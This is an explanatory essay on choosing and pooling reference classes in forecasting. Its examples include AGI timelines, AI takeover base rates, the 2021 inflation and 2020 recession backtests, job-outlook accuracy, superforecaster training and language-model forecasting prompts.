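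Reference classes inform the choice of N. Davidson asked how long comparable projects had taken. One of his classes was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and he listed 11 of them, with a median of 75 years to completion. He settled on a first-year chance of about 1/300, which gives 4% by 2036. When he counted researchers' work and computing power as trials, as well as years, his central estimate rose to 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He considered each class weak evidence.

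A forecaster also has to decide when to start counting. If the relevant era for participation began with ChatGPT in late 2022, no five-year window has ended since then, so n is zero and the estimate is 1/N. That estimate depends entirely on the choice of class, which was the original source of disagreement.

Davidson deliberately left out any evidence about how close researchers were to AGI, and lists this among the method's weaknesses. In the version that counts calendar years, the yearly chance of AGI was 1/364 after 2020 and would be 1/370 after 2026 if nobody had built AGI by then. The chance falls slightly even though AI improved enormously in between, because the formula only takes into account six more years without AGI.

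The formula is useful at least for showing how much of an answer comes from the record and how much from the starting belief. One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a LessWrong summary of the method, calls the approach "useless" and argues that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, but a five-year window is a clear enough trial.

### Pooling classes that disagree

Suppose a forecaster has three reference classes for the participation question. The American record gives a probability of 6%, a class of rich countries in calm periods gives 1%, and a class of places where one shock wiped out much of the work gives 40%. The last two figures are invented, but disagreements of this size are common.

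The simplest form of pooling, or combining several probabilities into one, is the arithmetic mean:

(1 + 6 + 40) ÷ 3 = 15.7%

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so here they are 1/99, 6/94 and 40/60. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives about 0.0755, which converts back to a probability of 7.0%.

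The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one of the classes is correct and the forecaster doesn't know which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for it using two experts who give probabilities of 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The case for the arithmetic mean is clearer when the estimates are further apart. If one engineer gives a dam a 50% chance of bursting tonight and another says one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds gives about 0.003%, which is far too low when the first engineer may be right.

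The geometric mean suits forecasts from people who have each weighed all their evidence but know different things. If an outsider says 10% and an insider says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is 5.05%. If the insider says 0.01% instead, the arithmetic mean is still about 5%, so it loses most of the insider's information. The geometric mean drops from 1.0% to 0.3%.

Unlike the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean also gives the same result whether a forecaster updates on new evidence before or after pooling the classes. Suppose everyone agrees that some news should double the odds of a fall in participation. With the arithmetic mean, a forecaster who doubles the odds in each class and then pools gets 23.5%, but one who pools first gets 27.1%. With the geometric mean, both get 13.1%.

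Tests with real forecasters mildly favor the geometric mean. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that it beat the arithmetic mean and the median on about 1,300 people's forecasts for 69 geopolitical questions. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, its Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better) was 0.130, against 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores by more than changing the rule for combining them did.

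These tests pooled people's forecasts, not reference classes. The class of calm years only shows what happened in those years, and doesn't reflect a considered judgment that AI will change little. Replacing its 1% with 0.01% would barely change the arithmetic mean but would cut the geometric mean from 7.0% to 1.6%. A class with a rate of zero would make the geometric mean zero.

### A 400-fold gap from one class

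Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) collects reference classes for two outcomes of superhuman AI: human extinction, and AI taking over resources that people now control. One class treats such an AI as a newly intelligent species and uses the share of resources that such species have captured. The figures range from less than one in ten billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99%, more than 400 times their geometric mean of 0.0141%.

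Much of the spread comes from how he counted species. Humans have taken over a great deal, but chimpanzees and other clever primates haven't, so he often entered the human figure three times, once unchanged, once divided by the eight great ape species, and once divided by about 450 primate species. For example, half of large animal species died out soon after humans arrived, which he entered as 50%, 6.25% and 0.11%. Although all three figures describe the same extinctions, the arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest, and the smallest greatly lowers the geometric mean.

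Averaged over all his classes, the chance of extinction within fifty years is about 4% using the arithmetic mean and 0.03% using the geometric mean. He replaced zeros with the next-lowest value because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero.

How he counts cases also matters when he applies the Jeffreys rule to inventions that people could have feared would end humanity, none of which did. The rule gives 0.6% if he counts all of the roughly 80 inventions separately, and 6.3% if he groups them into about seven categories.

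Freitas-Groff calls this a rough exercise, and some of the averages can't be right. His figures for AI's share of the economy run from 34.3% to 69.3%, but he gives their arithmetic mean as 30.5%, which is below the lowest figure, probably because his weights don't add up to one. This error is far too small to explain a 400-fold gap, but it means his figures aren't reliable to three digits.

He accepts that people can play reference class tennis with a list like this, but thinks it is still informative because it shows which class someone has to rely on to reach a high or low number. In his own list, the more weight people give to what humans did to other animals, the more they will worry about AI.

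### Mixing scenarios

A forecaster can use each reference class in the scenario where it applies, instead of averaging the classes. The forecaster multiplies the probability of each AI scenario by the chance of a three-point fall in that scenario, then adds the results to get the overall chance. The probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress can come from the economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute.

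Under slow progress, the American record is a fair guide, so the chance of a fall is about 6%. For rapid progress, the economists' median forecast was 59.1% participation in 2030 and 55.0% in 2050. A straight line between the two gives about 58.9% in 2031, almost exactly the threshold, so the chance is about even. The figure for moderate progress is a judgment, say 10%. The total is:

0.39 × 6% + 0.47 × 10% + 0.14 × 50% = 14%

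This is still an arithmetic mean, but its weights are now the probabilities of the scenarios, which people can argue about. Somebody who thinks AI has advanced enough to give rapid progress a 50% chance, and reduces the probabilities of the other two scenarios in proportion, gets a 29% overall probability of a fall. Somebody who accepts the 14% for rapid progress but thinks firms would adopt AI slowly might put the chance of a fall in that scenario at 20% instead of 50%, and gets 10% overall. The two can see that the first disputes AI's capabilities and the second its effects.

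Mixing still requires judgment. The survey's respondents started from a participation rate of 62.6% at the beginning of 2025, and the rate has dropped by 0.8 points since then. If they answered today, they might expect a lower rate in 2031.

### When the size of the fall matters more than its chance

A 14% chance of a fall of three points or more doesn't specify how large the fall would be. A three-point fall would take about 8 million American adults out of the labor force and a ten-point fall about 27 million, but both would count as a yes.

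Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks yes-or-no forecasts are a poor guide to risk. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), he argues that there is no typical economic collapse, so the probability of "a collapse" can't measure the harm. He compares such forecasts to health insurance that pays a fixed sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness.

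The argument depends on how quickly cases become rarer as they get larger. Heights have thin tails, so most people above some great height are only just above it. War deaths have fat tails, and the average toll among wars above a given threshold is the same multiple of that threshold, however high it is. The multiple is α ÷ (α − 1), where a smaller α means fatter tails. If α is 1.5, the multiple is 3. Two forecasters could therefore agree on a 6% chance of a fall of at least three points, while one expects such falls to average just over three points and the other expects nine.

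Participation can't fall below zero, so its possible decline is limited. The objection is stronger for prices, which have no ceiling in a hyperinflation, and for output after decades of uncertain growth. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, show that modest uncertainty about a growth rate becomes enormous uncertainty about the level. Suppose growth over twenty years is equally likely to be 2%, 10% or 30% a year. Growth at the average rate, 14%, would multiply output by about 14, but the average of the three outcomes is a 66-fold increase, nearly all of it from the 30% case. No single number describes that forecast well. Taleb and colleagues call superforecasting a "masquerade" and would study the extremes directly, as Dutch engineers do when they build dikes for the highest floods instead of the average sea level.

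Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that their program was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that resolve quickly, not to measure extreme risks. The organizers chose events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance. They also argue that Taleb's precautions need probabilities, because somebody has to decide which worst-case stories to take seriously. Without some sense of how likely each one is, anybody with a frightening story could veto a new technology.

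They illustrate the division of labor with rough curves based on tournament results. To catch half of all real threats, superforecasters would raise a false alarm in 16% of harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters in 31%. Better forecasting therefore makes each alarm more trustworthy, while the policymaker decides how many false alarms to tolerate. But to catch 99% of threats, superforecasters would raise a false alarm in 90% of harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters in 96%. By these curves, skill makes little difference to a government that can't risk missing a threat, which is close to Taleb's point.

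Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody had yet found how rare events must be before the methods stop helping. A forecaster can answer part of Taleb's objection by giving a probability for each of several falls in participation, such as three, six and ten points. The 14% probability of a three-point fall is within the range that tournaments have tested. The probability of a ten-point fall would probably be well outside it, though a finance ministry should fear that fall most.

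## Checking the method on shocks whose outcome is known

Nobody can score a forecast of labor force participation in 2031 for another five years, but forecasters faced a similar choice in the recession of 2020 and the inflation of 2021. They had estimated their models mostly on calm years and had to decide which older episodes to use instead. Economists can now compare what each choice would have predicted with what happened. The record is much longer for individual occupations, because the US government has published job outlooks since the 1940s.

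### The inflation of 2021

In January 2021 the Blue Chip consensus, an average of professional forecasts, put US inflation for the year at 2.0%. Monthly inflation, expressed as a yearly rate, actually averaged 6.9%. Forecasters raised their numbers slowly as the bad news came in. In February the Congressional Budget Office expected 1.9% for the year, and in July it expected 3.4%.

Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, blames the years that forecasters used to estimate their models. His benchmark is a simple model, estimated on data from 1960 to 2020, that predicts each month's inflation from the month before:

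next month = 0.49 + 0.86 × this month

The model also uses its latest error, but that only affects the first forecast. Wherever the forecasts start, they move toward 0.49 ÷ (1 − 0.86), or 3.5%. The high-inflation years 1973–80 made up only 96 of the 732 months, so they had little influence on the values 0.49 and 0.86. The average forecast for 2021 was 3.5%.

More elaborate models did no better. Five machine-learning models given about 128 economic series forecast 3.0% on average. A model whose parameters can change over time forecast 1.7%, because its parameters had just adjusted to the falling prices of early 2020.

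Stevanović corrected the simple model with data from the 1970s in three ways:

1. **Adding old errors.** He estimated the model on data up to January 1978, forecast the next twelve months and recorded how far each forecast missed. He then added each error to the forecast for the matching month of 2021. The 1978 forecast for three months ahead was 5.1 points too low, so the forecast for March 2021 rose from 3.5% to 8.6%.
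2. **Re-estimating on similar years.** He estimated the model on 1973–80 alone. The formula became 0.83 + 0.90 × this month, which drifts toward 8.3%.
3. **Weighting by the oil price.** He kept every year but gave more weight to months when the oil price was growing about as fast as in December 2020. A month whose growth rate differed by 23 points counted 61% as much as a perfect match, and one that differed by 46 points counted 14%. The weighted data held about as much information as 33 ordinary months.

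The last column below is the average size of the monthly misses, calculated from his monthly figures.

| Method | Average forecast for 2021 | Average monthly miss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.5% | 3.5 |
| Adding the errors from 1978 | 6.8% | 2.8 |
| Adding average errors from 96 starting dates, 1973–80 | 5.0% | 2.6 |
| Re-estimating on 1973–80 | 6.2% | 2.1 |
| Weighting by the oil price | 7.8% | 1.9 |
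| Actual inflation | 6.9% | |

Adding the 1978 errors gave a yearly average within 0.1 points of the actual one, but only because misses in different months canceled out. It put October at 4.7%, but the actual figure was 11.5%. It removed about a fifth of the monthly error, while weighting by the oil price removed almost half.

Stevanović argues that households also forecast from the years they remember. In a New York Fed survey from February 2021, the median forecast for inflation over the next year was 4.0% among Americans over 60 and 3.0% among those under 40. The older group had lived through the 1970s. But before 2020 it already expected about half a point more inflation than the younger group, so its more accurate forecast in 2021 came partly from a standing habit of expecting higher inflation.

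He also gave identical data to two AI models, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o. On the data available in January 2021, they forecast 3.9% inflation when told to answer as an economist who had worked through the 1970s, and 2.4% when told to answer as one who started in the mid-2000s. Both models had been trained on text that discussed the actual inflation of 2021, so the forecasts themselves mean little. The gap between the two roles is informative only if that knowledge affected both equally, which he has to assume.

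### How much hindsight went into choosing the 1970s

Stevanović used the 1970s to make a real-time forecast in May 2021. It was far above any other available, though the March figure of 6.3% was already out by then. The published exercise starts from December 2020, but he calculated it afterward.

He justifies the choice by pointing to strained supply chains, recovering oil prices and very loose monetary and fiscal policy, all visible at the end of 2020. He cites an index of supply-chain pressure, which he says was then four standard deviations above its average. But the New York Fed launched the index only in January 2022, and even its backdated values don't reach four until late 2021. A forecaster in 2020 could have read about shipping delays but couldn't have used this index.

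The result of adding old errors depends heavily on the dates chosen within the 1970s. Starting from 1974 or 1975, just before a recession brought inflation down, produces a negative forecast for 2021. Only starting dates between September 1977 and April 1979 consistently give 6% to 8%. Re-estimating is more stable, and 34 of the 56 periods Stevanović tried gave between 5.5% and 8.5%. Even so, 1973–80 gave 6.2% in one software package and 7.7% in another.

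Weighting by the oil price leaves the least room for hindsight, because the forecaster doesn't pick the years, but it is the least dependable of the three. For core consumer prices, which leave out food and energy, it gave 2.2%, the same as the uncorrected model, when the actual figure was 5.3%. In Stevanović's figures for eight other price indexes, re-estimating came closest five times, weighting by the oil price twice and adding old errors once.

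A forecaster could have tested the method in 2020 by applying it to an older surge. Stevanović did this for 1979, forecasting from December 1978 with the first oil shock as the precedent. Inflation in 1979 averaged 12.5%. The uncorrected model gives 8.0%, adding the errors from 1973 gives 12.9%, and re-estimating on 1973–75 gives 9.1%. Weighting by the oil price gives 7.7%, which is further from actual inflation than the uncorrected forecast.

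Inflation surged in both test years, so neither test can show how often the method raises a false alarm. In November 2010 a group of economists and investors warned in an open letter that the Federal Reserve's bond purchases risked inflation. Oil prices had more than doubled since early 2009 and monetary policy was very loose. Adding the 1978 errors to a forecast for 2011 would have put inflation above 6%, but actual inflation was about 3% and then averaged less than 2% for the rest of the decade. A fair backtest would include every date with similar warning signs.

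In July 2021 the White House Council of Economic Advisers compared six earlier bouts of inflation and judged 1946–48, not the 1970s, the closest match, because households then had savings to spend before factories could meet the demand. That inflation lasted about two years. Stevanović's data begin in 1960, so his methods could not have selected it. In the 2021 episode, yearly inflation stayed above 5% for just under two years and then fell without a recession. The model re-estimated on 1973–80 would have predicted inflation of more than 8% for 2023, when prices rose by about 3.4%.

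A forecaster who asked whether the same causes were at work would have picked out 1946 and 1973 in advance, because supply had fallen short of demand in both. The same question would have given the forecaster reason to doubt the calm decades as a reference class, which accounts for most of the improvement in the one-year forecast. The choice between 1946 and 1973 mattered more for forecasting how long the inflation would last, and at the end of 2020 there was little evidence to decide between them.

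### The recession of 2020

Stevanović, Claudia Foroni and Massimiliano Marcellino had earlier applied the same idea to the pandemic recession. They took the errors that growth models had made during the 2008 financial crisis and the recovery, and added them to the models' forecasts for 2020. The corrected estimates for the first quarter were closer to the actual figures. The corrected forecasts for the following quarters pointed to a slow recovery with lasting damage to growth.

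The US economy recovered faster than expected. Output fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the spring of 2020, more than twice as far as in the 2008 crisis, but it was back at its old level by early 2021. The same recovery took about three years after 2008. Unemployment dropped from 14.8% in April 2020 to 6.7% in December, whereas after the financial crisis it took six years to go from 10% to 5%.

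Other economists chose precedents that looked more like a pandemic. Sydney Ludvigson, Sai Ma and Serena Ng used costly disasters in the United States since 1980, such as Hurricane Katrina. They measured how production and jobs responded in the following months and scaled up the response. In one scenario, a shock of 60 standard deviations that lasts three months cuts industrial production by about 13% and eliminates 24 million service jobs over ten months. In reality, employers cut about 22 million jobs in two months and had restored more than half of them by December.

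The number of lost jobs depends on the assumed size of the shock, 60 standard deviations. In a model of this kind, a shock half as large does half the damage, so 30 standard deviations would have meant 12 million lost jobs. Past disasters provided evidence on how the damage develops over time, but the three economists had to choose the size themselves, because no disaster in their data came close to it.

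Robert Barro, José Ursúa and Joanna Weng used the influenza pandemic of 1918–20 as the basis for a plausible worst case for the coronavirus. They estimated that influenza, separately from the First World War, had reduced GDP by 6% and consumption by 8% in a typical country. US output fell by much less than that in 2020 as a whole, but output in both Britain and Spain fell by about 10% or more. The coronavirus killed a far smaller share of people than the influenza had, but most of the economic loss came from closures and from people staying at home, so output could fall by more than a worst case based on deaths.

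Giorgio Primiceri and Andrea Tambalotti treated the pandemic as a new mixture of the shocks that had driven earlier business cycles, rather than picking a single episode, and made separate assumptions about how long it would last. This at least lets others dispute the forecaster's assumption about duration.

Policymakers at the Federal Reserve were too gloomy as well. In June 2020 their median forecast was that unemployment would end the year at 9.3%, with output 6.5% lower than a year before. The first reported fall in output was about 2.5%.

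By May 2020, though not in March, there was evidence that natural disasters were a better precedent for the recovery than the 2008 financial crisis. The April jobs report showed that nearly four in five unemployed Americans were on temporary layoff, compared with roughly one in ten in 2009. Their employers had closed but still existed, which is more like a town after a hurricane than an economy after a banking collapse. Looking at the causes stage by stage would therefore have favored natural disasters as a guide to rehiring. It would not have predicted the trillions of dollars in government support or the arrival of vaccines within a year, both of which sped up the recovery.

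### Eighty years of job outlooks

The first Occupational Outlook Handbook, a government guide to careers, appeared in 1949, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Formal numerical projections followed in the 1960s. The economist Maxim Massenkoff checked the outlooks from the 1940s to the 1990s against later employment in *How predictable is job destruction?*, a working paper from October 2025.

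The Indicator from Planet Money's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026) reports that the third of occupations with the best outlooks grew by 57% over two decades, compared with 12% for the third with the worst. Total US employment grew by a third to a half over most twenty-year stretches in that period. The occupations with the worst outlooks therefore became a smaller share of total employment, but as a group they still added jobs.

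The Indicator also reports that the Bureau has been right roughly 70% of the time about whether an occupation would grow or shrink. That figure needs a baseline for comparison, because if 65% of occupations grew in some decade, predicting growth for every occupation would be right 65% of the time.

A harder test is to compare the outlooks with a straight line extended from each occupation's past employment. The Indicator describes the outlooks as better than this. Massenkoff, who now works at Anthropic, wrote in a later report there with Peter McCrory that the official forecasts "have added little predictive value beyond linear extrapolation". Both can be true if the outlooks are only slightly better, and Massenkoff's own wording is probably the safer guide.

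In effect, the best reference class for an occupation was usually its own recent past. Forecasters could have chosen it beforehand, and its success on cases not used to build the forecast supports that choice. The test covers hundreds of occupations over several decades, far more cases than any national shock provides.

Forecasts based on what a technology could do have a worse record. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a well-known attempt to identify jobs that could move abroad, which labeled about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate. Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute compared two standard rankings of jobs by exposure to AI with the federal job figures for 2025. One ranking had a correlation of +0.28 with employment growth, whereas a good predictor of job losses would have a negative correlation. Clerical and sales jobs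 fell sharply while much professional and managerial work grew, although the rankings rated a lot of professional work as at least as exposed.

Straight-line projections fail when a technology arrives that the past data don't reflect. In the 1940s, the Handbook's outlook for telegraph operators was benign. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025) finds that official projections often get the direction right but understate the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. The Bureau projected 23% growth for data scientists, but the actual figure was 553%. It also expected retail sales jobs to hold steady, but they began to decline after 2014.

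An occupation's own trend is a sensible starting point for most jobs, but it tends to be wrong in the situation that worries people about AI. A forecaster who expects a break from the trend should say how large it will be, and could start by doubling or tripling the projected change, since past projections were too small by that factor.

### What to write down now

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Handel (2026), in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, argues against the prediction of mass job losses that many people drew from their study. Although total US employment has grown since 2013, nobody can score the estimate, because it described what machines might be able to do, gave no firm date and attached no probability to actual losses.

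A forecaster can avoid this by filing a short record with the forecast. The example question is whether labor force participation will fall three points by 2031.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome, source and date | Participation of 58.8% or lower in November 2031, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics first publishes it |
| Rule for admitting past cases | Every separate five-year window since 1950 |
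| Forecast from the class alone | 5.9% |
| Final forecast and reason for the change | 14%, after adding the surveyed economists' AI scenarios |
| Classes considered and rejected | Windows since 2000 only, which give 14.3% |
| Earlier check | Participation in November 2028 |
| Evidence that would change the class | Displaced office workers staying out of work much longer than factory workers did |

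Specifying the first published figure matters because statisticians revise their data. They first reported that US output fell by 3.5% in 2020, but the revised figure is a little over 2%. Definitions of jobs change too, so Metaculus settles its questions about occupations by the 2025 classification, even if the government later adopts a new one.

Metaculus keeps forecasters' full probability distributions as well as the medians, so it is possible to check whether the forecasters were overconfident. But the published forecast changes whenever somebody enters a new one, so anyone who wants to score it later should save a dated copy. Only the five professional forecasters have to explain their reasoning, so for everyone else the record will show whether the forecast was accurate but not which precedents led to it.

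Recording the reference class's forecast alongside the final, adjusted forecast lets reviewers score the two separately. Otherwise, a good adjustment can hide a poorly chosen class. The rejected classes need scores too, or people will remember only the precedent that happened to fit.

A single outcome will not settle much. In the invented example about participation, one class gave a three-point fall a 1% chance and another gave it 40%. If the fall happens, that outcome was 40 times as likely under the second class as under the first. If it doesn't, the outcome was only 1.65 times as likely under the first (0.99 ÷ 0.60). Five years without such a fall would therefore be weak evidence against the second class.

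Smaller and earlier questions help. With ten independent questions like this one and no falls, the ratio would be 1.65 to the tenth power, or about 150 to 1. Metaculus already asks about health care, aerospace and technology jobs in Washington State up to 2027. The Bureau's projections for 2024–34 can be another test. Massenkoff and McCrory found that projected growth was 0.6 points lower for each additional ten points of an occupation's work that people already do with AI, so researchers can compare that slope with the actual one as each year's figures arrive.

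Massenkoff and McCrory also chose their measure of harm before any clear harm had appeared. They compare unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI and those with no exposure, and estimate that they could detect a difference of about one percentage point. Fixing the comparison in advance stops researchers from later picking whichever group supports their view. But a recession that hit office workers hardest would also widen this gap.

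## What superforecasting research shows when forecasters dispute the class

Economists have only a few past shocks on which to test a reference class, but psychologists have scored tens of thousands of forecasts about wars, elections and prices. Their research shows fairly clearly that reference classes help when a suitable one exists. The main evidence on disputed classes comes from two projects in which forecasters argued for weeks or months about the risks of AI.

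### An hour of training

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, held forecasting tournaments between university teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Each year, its thousands of volunteers answered questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that the project ran alongside the tournaments. The project randomly assigned volunteers to a training course or a control group. The course took less than an hour and taught people to find comparison classes (another name for reference classes) and their base rates, average several estimates, use statistical models with care and watch for common biases.

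| Tournament | Trained forecasters | Control group | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

These are good results for an hour's work, but they don't show that reference classes caused the improvement. In the first year, the researchers also tested a course that left out reference classes and taught people to question their assumptions, look for causes and imagine the best and worst cases. The 113 people who took it improved by 11%, about the same as those who learned about base rates. The project then merged the two courses, so the results from later years don't show their separate effects.

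In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the course's ten principles they had used in an explanation. Forecasts with the comparison-class box ticked were more accurate than both forecasts with no box ticked and the control group's forecasts. Forecasts with the "post-mortem" box ticked were less accurate, probably because people write post-mortems after a forecast has missed. These are correlations, so they don't establish which habits cause accuracy.

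The comparison also covers only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. If the course encouraged weaker forecasters to drop out, some of the improvement would come from their absence.

### What accurate forecasters write

In 2019 another IARPA tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between June 20 and September 30. One forecaster reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another pointed out that the last such launch had been in 2017. North Korea fired only short-range missiles in that period, so the date of the last launch was the better guide, though the country launched a medium-range missile from the sea two days after the question closed.

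A single question can't show which habit is better. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained a program to recognize comparison classes in written rationales, using 200 examples, half of which contained one. The program learned to look for words such as "last", "average" and "year", and its ratings correlated at 0.52 with those of human readers. A second program measured how far forecasters weighed opposing views in their rationales.

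| | Paid online workers, 2019 | Good Judgment Project, 2011–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the sample | 485 forecasters | 1,948 yearly records of forecasters |
| Correlation of accuracy with comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Correlation of accuracy with weighing opposing views | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Comparison classes account for between 3% and 10% of the differences in accuracy between people, based on the squared correlations. That is modest, but few other features of the rationales accounted for as much. Longer rationales also went with greater accuracy and mentioned comparison classes more often, so part of the correlation may come from effort.

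The project also told some trained forecasters that it would judge them on how well their rationales followed the course, instead of on their accuracy. Their rationales grew by about 21 words, and their accuracy rose by 0.04 standard deviations, compared with gains of 0.09 from the training itself and 0.18 from working in a team. A finance ministry that only required every forecast to cite a reference class should expect longer memos and slightly better forecasts.

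The program can only detect whether a forecaster mentioned past cases. In the dispute over whether Ghislaine Maxwell would survive 2020, it would have given full credit to the side that relied on actuarial tables for 58-year-old women. The study doesn't show whether accurate forecasters choose better reference classes or just use them more often.

### Several analogies are better than one

Two sets of experiments address the problem of choosing precedents more directly. In 2007, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong published a test of a method they called structured analogies. They gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts with the names disguised and asked them to choose how each ended from a short list. In one, artists had occupied a gallery and were demanding money from their government. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing.

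Other experts first listed similar conflicts they knew of, rated how similar each was, and said which of the answer options matched its outcome. An administrator then used a fixed rule to turn these notes into a forecast. This raised accuracy to 46%, and to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting the experts work together did not help.

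In 2012, Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer reported similar results from business. They asked private equity investors to forecast the return on a deal they were considering, and then to recall how comparable past deals had turned out. The forecasts were about 50% higher than the returns the investors remembered, and many investors lowered their forecasts after making the comparison. In a second study, a weighted set of similar films gave better revenue forecasts than a single analogy.

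The condition about direct experience matters for economic shocks. An expert on strikes may have experienced several, but nobody alive experienced the Industrial Revolution, and the economists who know the Soviet collapse best disagree about why output fell. Someone who lists seven precedents for AI is therefore using the method without the condition under which it worked best. The fixed rule is easier to apply to these shocks, and it stops forecasters from listing five precedents and then following their favorite without saying so.

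### The same advice for language models

Researchers can test forecasting advice more cheaply on language models than on people, because a model will answer the same question under dozens of different instructions. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for probabilities on 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024. They then repeated the questions with 37 different additions to the prompt. The models' Brier scores averaged about 0.22, which is better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

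| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change in Brier score, simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Say how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Reason in a Bayesian way (start from a probability and update it on the evidence) | +0.030 | +0.025 |

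Asking for base rates improved the score, where lower is better, by 5% to 9%, which is close to what an hour's training did for people. But the gain was statistically significant only in the simpler analysis, which ignores that all the models answered the same questions. Asking for several reference classes made no significant difference in either analysis. Telling the models to reason in a Bayesian way clearly worsened their scores. It moved their forecasts to an average of 20 points away from 50%, compared with 13 points under the plain prompt, and the extra confidence wasn't justified.

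When Schoenegger and colleagues combined the base-rate instruction with a request to reason step by step, the gain disappeared. Their questions came from *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that uses only events whose outcomes are still unknown. The models they tested are now old, and AI forecasters have improved a great deal. Expert forecasters beat the best language model in the benchmark's first results. The typical member of the public once ranked second on its leaderboard, but had dropped to 22nd by October 2025 as AI models moved ahead.

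*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) collects eleven Metaculus analyses up to May 2026. Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten teams of the best bots in each of four quarterly comparisons, and they still led the individual models in May. If the trends continue, models would catch up with human forecasters in about November 2026 on ForecastBench and June 2027 on Metaculus's own leaderboard, though both estimates have wide margins of error.

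Metaculus also surveyed the bot makers in its autumn 2025 tournament. Among the prize winners, bots that rigorously calculated base rates scored higher (a correlation of 0.38). Of the top 15, 40% did so, compared with 7% of the lower half of the winners. A third of the winners also had their bots look up similar questions that had already resolved, and none of the other entrants did. Counting past cases probably helps because it gives a bot new information, whereas a model that is only told to consider base rates has to rely on what it learned in training. But only 39 bot makers answered, and the better ones may have done everything more carefully.

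### Most of these questions had a usable class

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that resolve quickly. The 2019 questions were open for 97 days on average. Seven in ten concerned politics and international relations, and one in seven economics or finance. One was whether London's FTSE 100 share index would fall 10% within any five business days over the next six months. A forecaster can count how often that has happened in decades of trading data, which are clearly relevant even if people disagree about which decades to use.

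In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, one of the few tests over longer periods, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. On some subjects, the specialists could beat a simple extrapolation of base rates even after 25 years, although they were far less accurate than forecasters usually are over a year or two. Changes of both kinds are rare but have happened many times, so a forecaster could find a base rate for them, whereas a labor market in which machines can do most office work has never existed.

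### Four months of persuasion

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether people who disagreed about catastrophes could persuade each other. The 169 participants were about half superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another team. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

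Superforecasters and AI experts mostly failed to persuade each other about AI, even though both groups had the same incentives and had seen each other's reasoning. The median superforecaster ended with a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert ended with 3%. The two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years, so they had little to argue about on the short-term questions.

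One possible explanation was that the participants had not engaged with each other's arguments for long enough. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the institute tested this in April and May 2023 and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. For eight weeks the two groups read, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31. By the end, both groups could summarize the other side's case well.

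The skeptics and the worried participants were forecasting an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The median skeptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median worried participant moved from 25% to 20%, but little of that change came from the skeptics' arguments. Six worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said governments and the public had begun taking AI more seriously that spring. Only one cited a better understanding of a base rate, how often animal species died out after humans arrived.

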